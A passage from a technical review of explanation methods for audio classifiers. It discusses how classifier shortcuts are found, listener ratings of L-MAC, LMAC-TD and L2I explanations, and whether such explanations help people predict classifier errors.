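Recall here is the share of clips the classifier labelled correctly, calculated separately for target clips and other clips and then averaged. It fell significantly for every pair except the dog and clock, so four classifiers had learned a shortcut. To find these shortcuts from explanations, the researchers kept the most important tenth of each clip and had six audio-language models describe it. A text model then condensed the descriptions from 30 clips into a few concepts, and the researchers kept those on which at least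 three of the six models agreed. This method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts but described the wind only vaguely.

However, randomly chosen segments from the clips with laughter would probably also have produced the concept "laughter". The researchers note that the concept never appeared for the classifier trained without laughter, but they may have explained that classifier only on clips that contained no laughter. The dog and clock are a partial control, because the clock was present and no clock concept appeared. Clocks are often quiet, though, so a comparison with random segments would be more convincing.

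### What listeners preferred

To test L-MAC, the trained decoder that explains a decision by masking the recording, Paissan and colleagues asked 15 people to rate explanations of nine recordings from 0 to 100. Four recordings came from the website of the older method, Listen-to-Interpret (L2I), and five were new mixtures of two sounds. The listeners saw the predicted class and judged how well each explanation matched it. They were also told to pay attention to audio quality.

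The table shows the average ratings next to masking scores from a much larger set of mixtures. Both fine-tuned versions used the same strength, but the selective one required a closer match between the mask and the target sound.

| | Rating, L2I's recordings | Rating, new mixtures | Average drop (lower is better) | Input fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 4.82 | 0.81 |
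| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 66.7 | 10.67 | 0.70 |
| L-MAC, selectively fine-tuned | 63.7 | 67.2 | 8.12 | 0.74 |
| L2I | 55.1 | 50.8 | 25.65 | 0.35 |

L-MAC led L2I by 13 points on the new mixtures but by only 4 on the examples that L2I's designers had published. The designers may have picked examples where L2I worked well, or Paissan and colleagues' adaptation of L2I may have been weaker than the original.

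Fine-tuning raised the rating on the new mixtures by about 3 points, a small gain for a test with 15 listeners and five recordings. On the larger set, fine-tuning roughly doubled the average drop and lowered input fidelity, so more of the explanations failed to preserve the predicted class. Paissan and colleagues describe the loss of faithfulness as slight. That description fits the weakest fine-tuning they tried, which lowered input fidelity only to 0.78, but the listeners rated explanations from a stronger fine-tuning.

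Mancini and colleagues repeated the study for LMAC-TD, which works on the waveform, with 19 listeners and nine recordings. Each listener gave one score that covered both the match with the predicted class and the audio quality. When its mask network had access to the classifier's layers, LMAC-TD received higher average ratings than L-MAC, fine-tuned L-MAC and L2I. Without that access, it was rated about as highly as the original L-MAC and still higher than L2I.

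Listeners liked explanations from a mask network that received nothing from the classifier about the clip as much as they liked L-MAC's. This could happen because neither study asked about anything that only the classifier could reveal, so the ratings measure plausibility and sound quality. If someone had secretly replaced an explanation with a clean studio recording of the dog in the clip, listeners would probably have rated it very highly. If the classifier had mistaken rain for frying, a faithful explanation would have contained the rain, and listeners who saw the label "frying" would have marked it down.

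Explanations can be pleasant to listen to without being less faithful. In LMAC-TD, access to the classifier's layers improved both the listeners' ratings and most of the masking scores. In L-MAC, the conflict between pleasantness and faithfulness comes from fine-tuning. Of the two fine-tuned versions that listeners rated, the selective one did better on both ratings and both scores, so part of the loss in faithfulness was avoidable.

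Listeners can also help researchers form hypotheses. *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people listened to speech rebuilt from the regions Grad-CAM marked for a fake-speech detector. The experimenters concluded that the detector used the buzziness and rhythm of the speech. But cutting patches out of a spectrogram can make speech sound buzzy, so listeners would also need to hear speech rebuilt from random patches.

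### Whether explanations help people use a classifier

An explanation helps a user if it lets them predict what the classifier will do or notice when it is wrong. Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, came closest to testing this. They built a network that recognises eight emotions in actors' voices and provides several kinds of explanation for its predictions. These included a saliency map based on Grad-CAM, which marked the important moments in the speech, and a counterfactual, which was a synthetic version of the same recording with a different emotion. The network also described the differences between the two versions using familiar terms such as loudness, average pitch and speaking rate.

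In a controlled study of people's decisions and trust, participants benefited from the counterfactuals and the descriptions but not from the saliency maps. Zhang and Lim argue that a saliency map marks a moment without explaining why it matters, and that spectrograms are too technical for most people. Their result covers only one network and one way of drawing the map. Counterfactuals can also mislead, because a synthetic voice might sound happy to a person while the classifier still labels it sad.

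More recent work has moved towards explanations in words. *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses conventional explanation methods to guide a language model that describes suspicious moments in a recording. It reports, partly from human evaluation, that the descriptions became more specific and better located in time. People could rate the descriptions highly on both counts without getting any better at spotting the detector's mistakes. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes suggest that people could use their concepts to audit a classifier, but they did not test this.

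It is hard to find evidence that activation maps or listenable explanations help people predict or correct an audio classifier. Xu and colleagues write that the practical benefit of interpreting their maps remains unclear. The classifier that learned to associate coughs with happiness would be a good one to test this on. Researchers could give one group of people only the recordings and predictions, and another group the explanations as well. Both groups would then predict how the classifier would label new recordings, including sad speech with a cough and happy speech without one.
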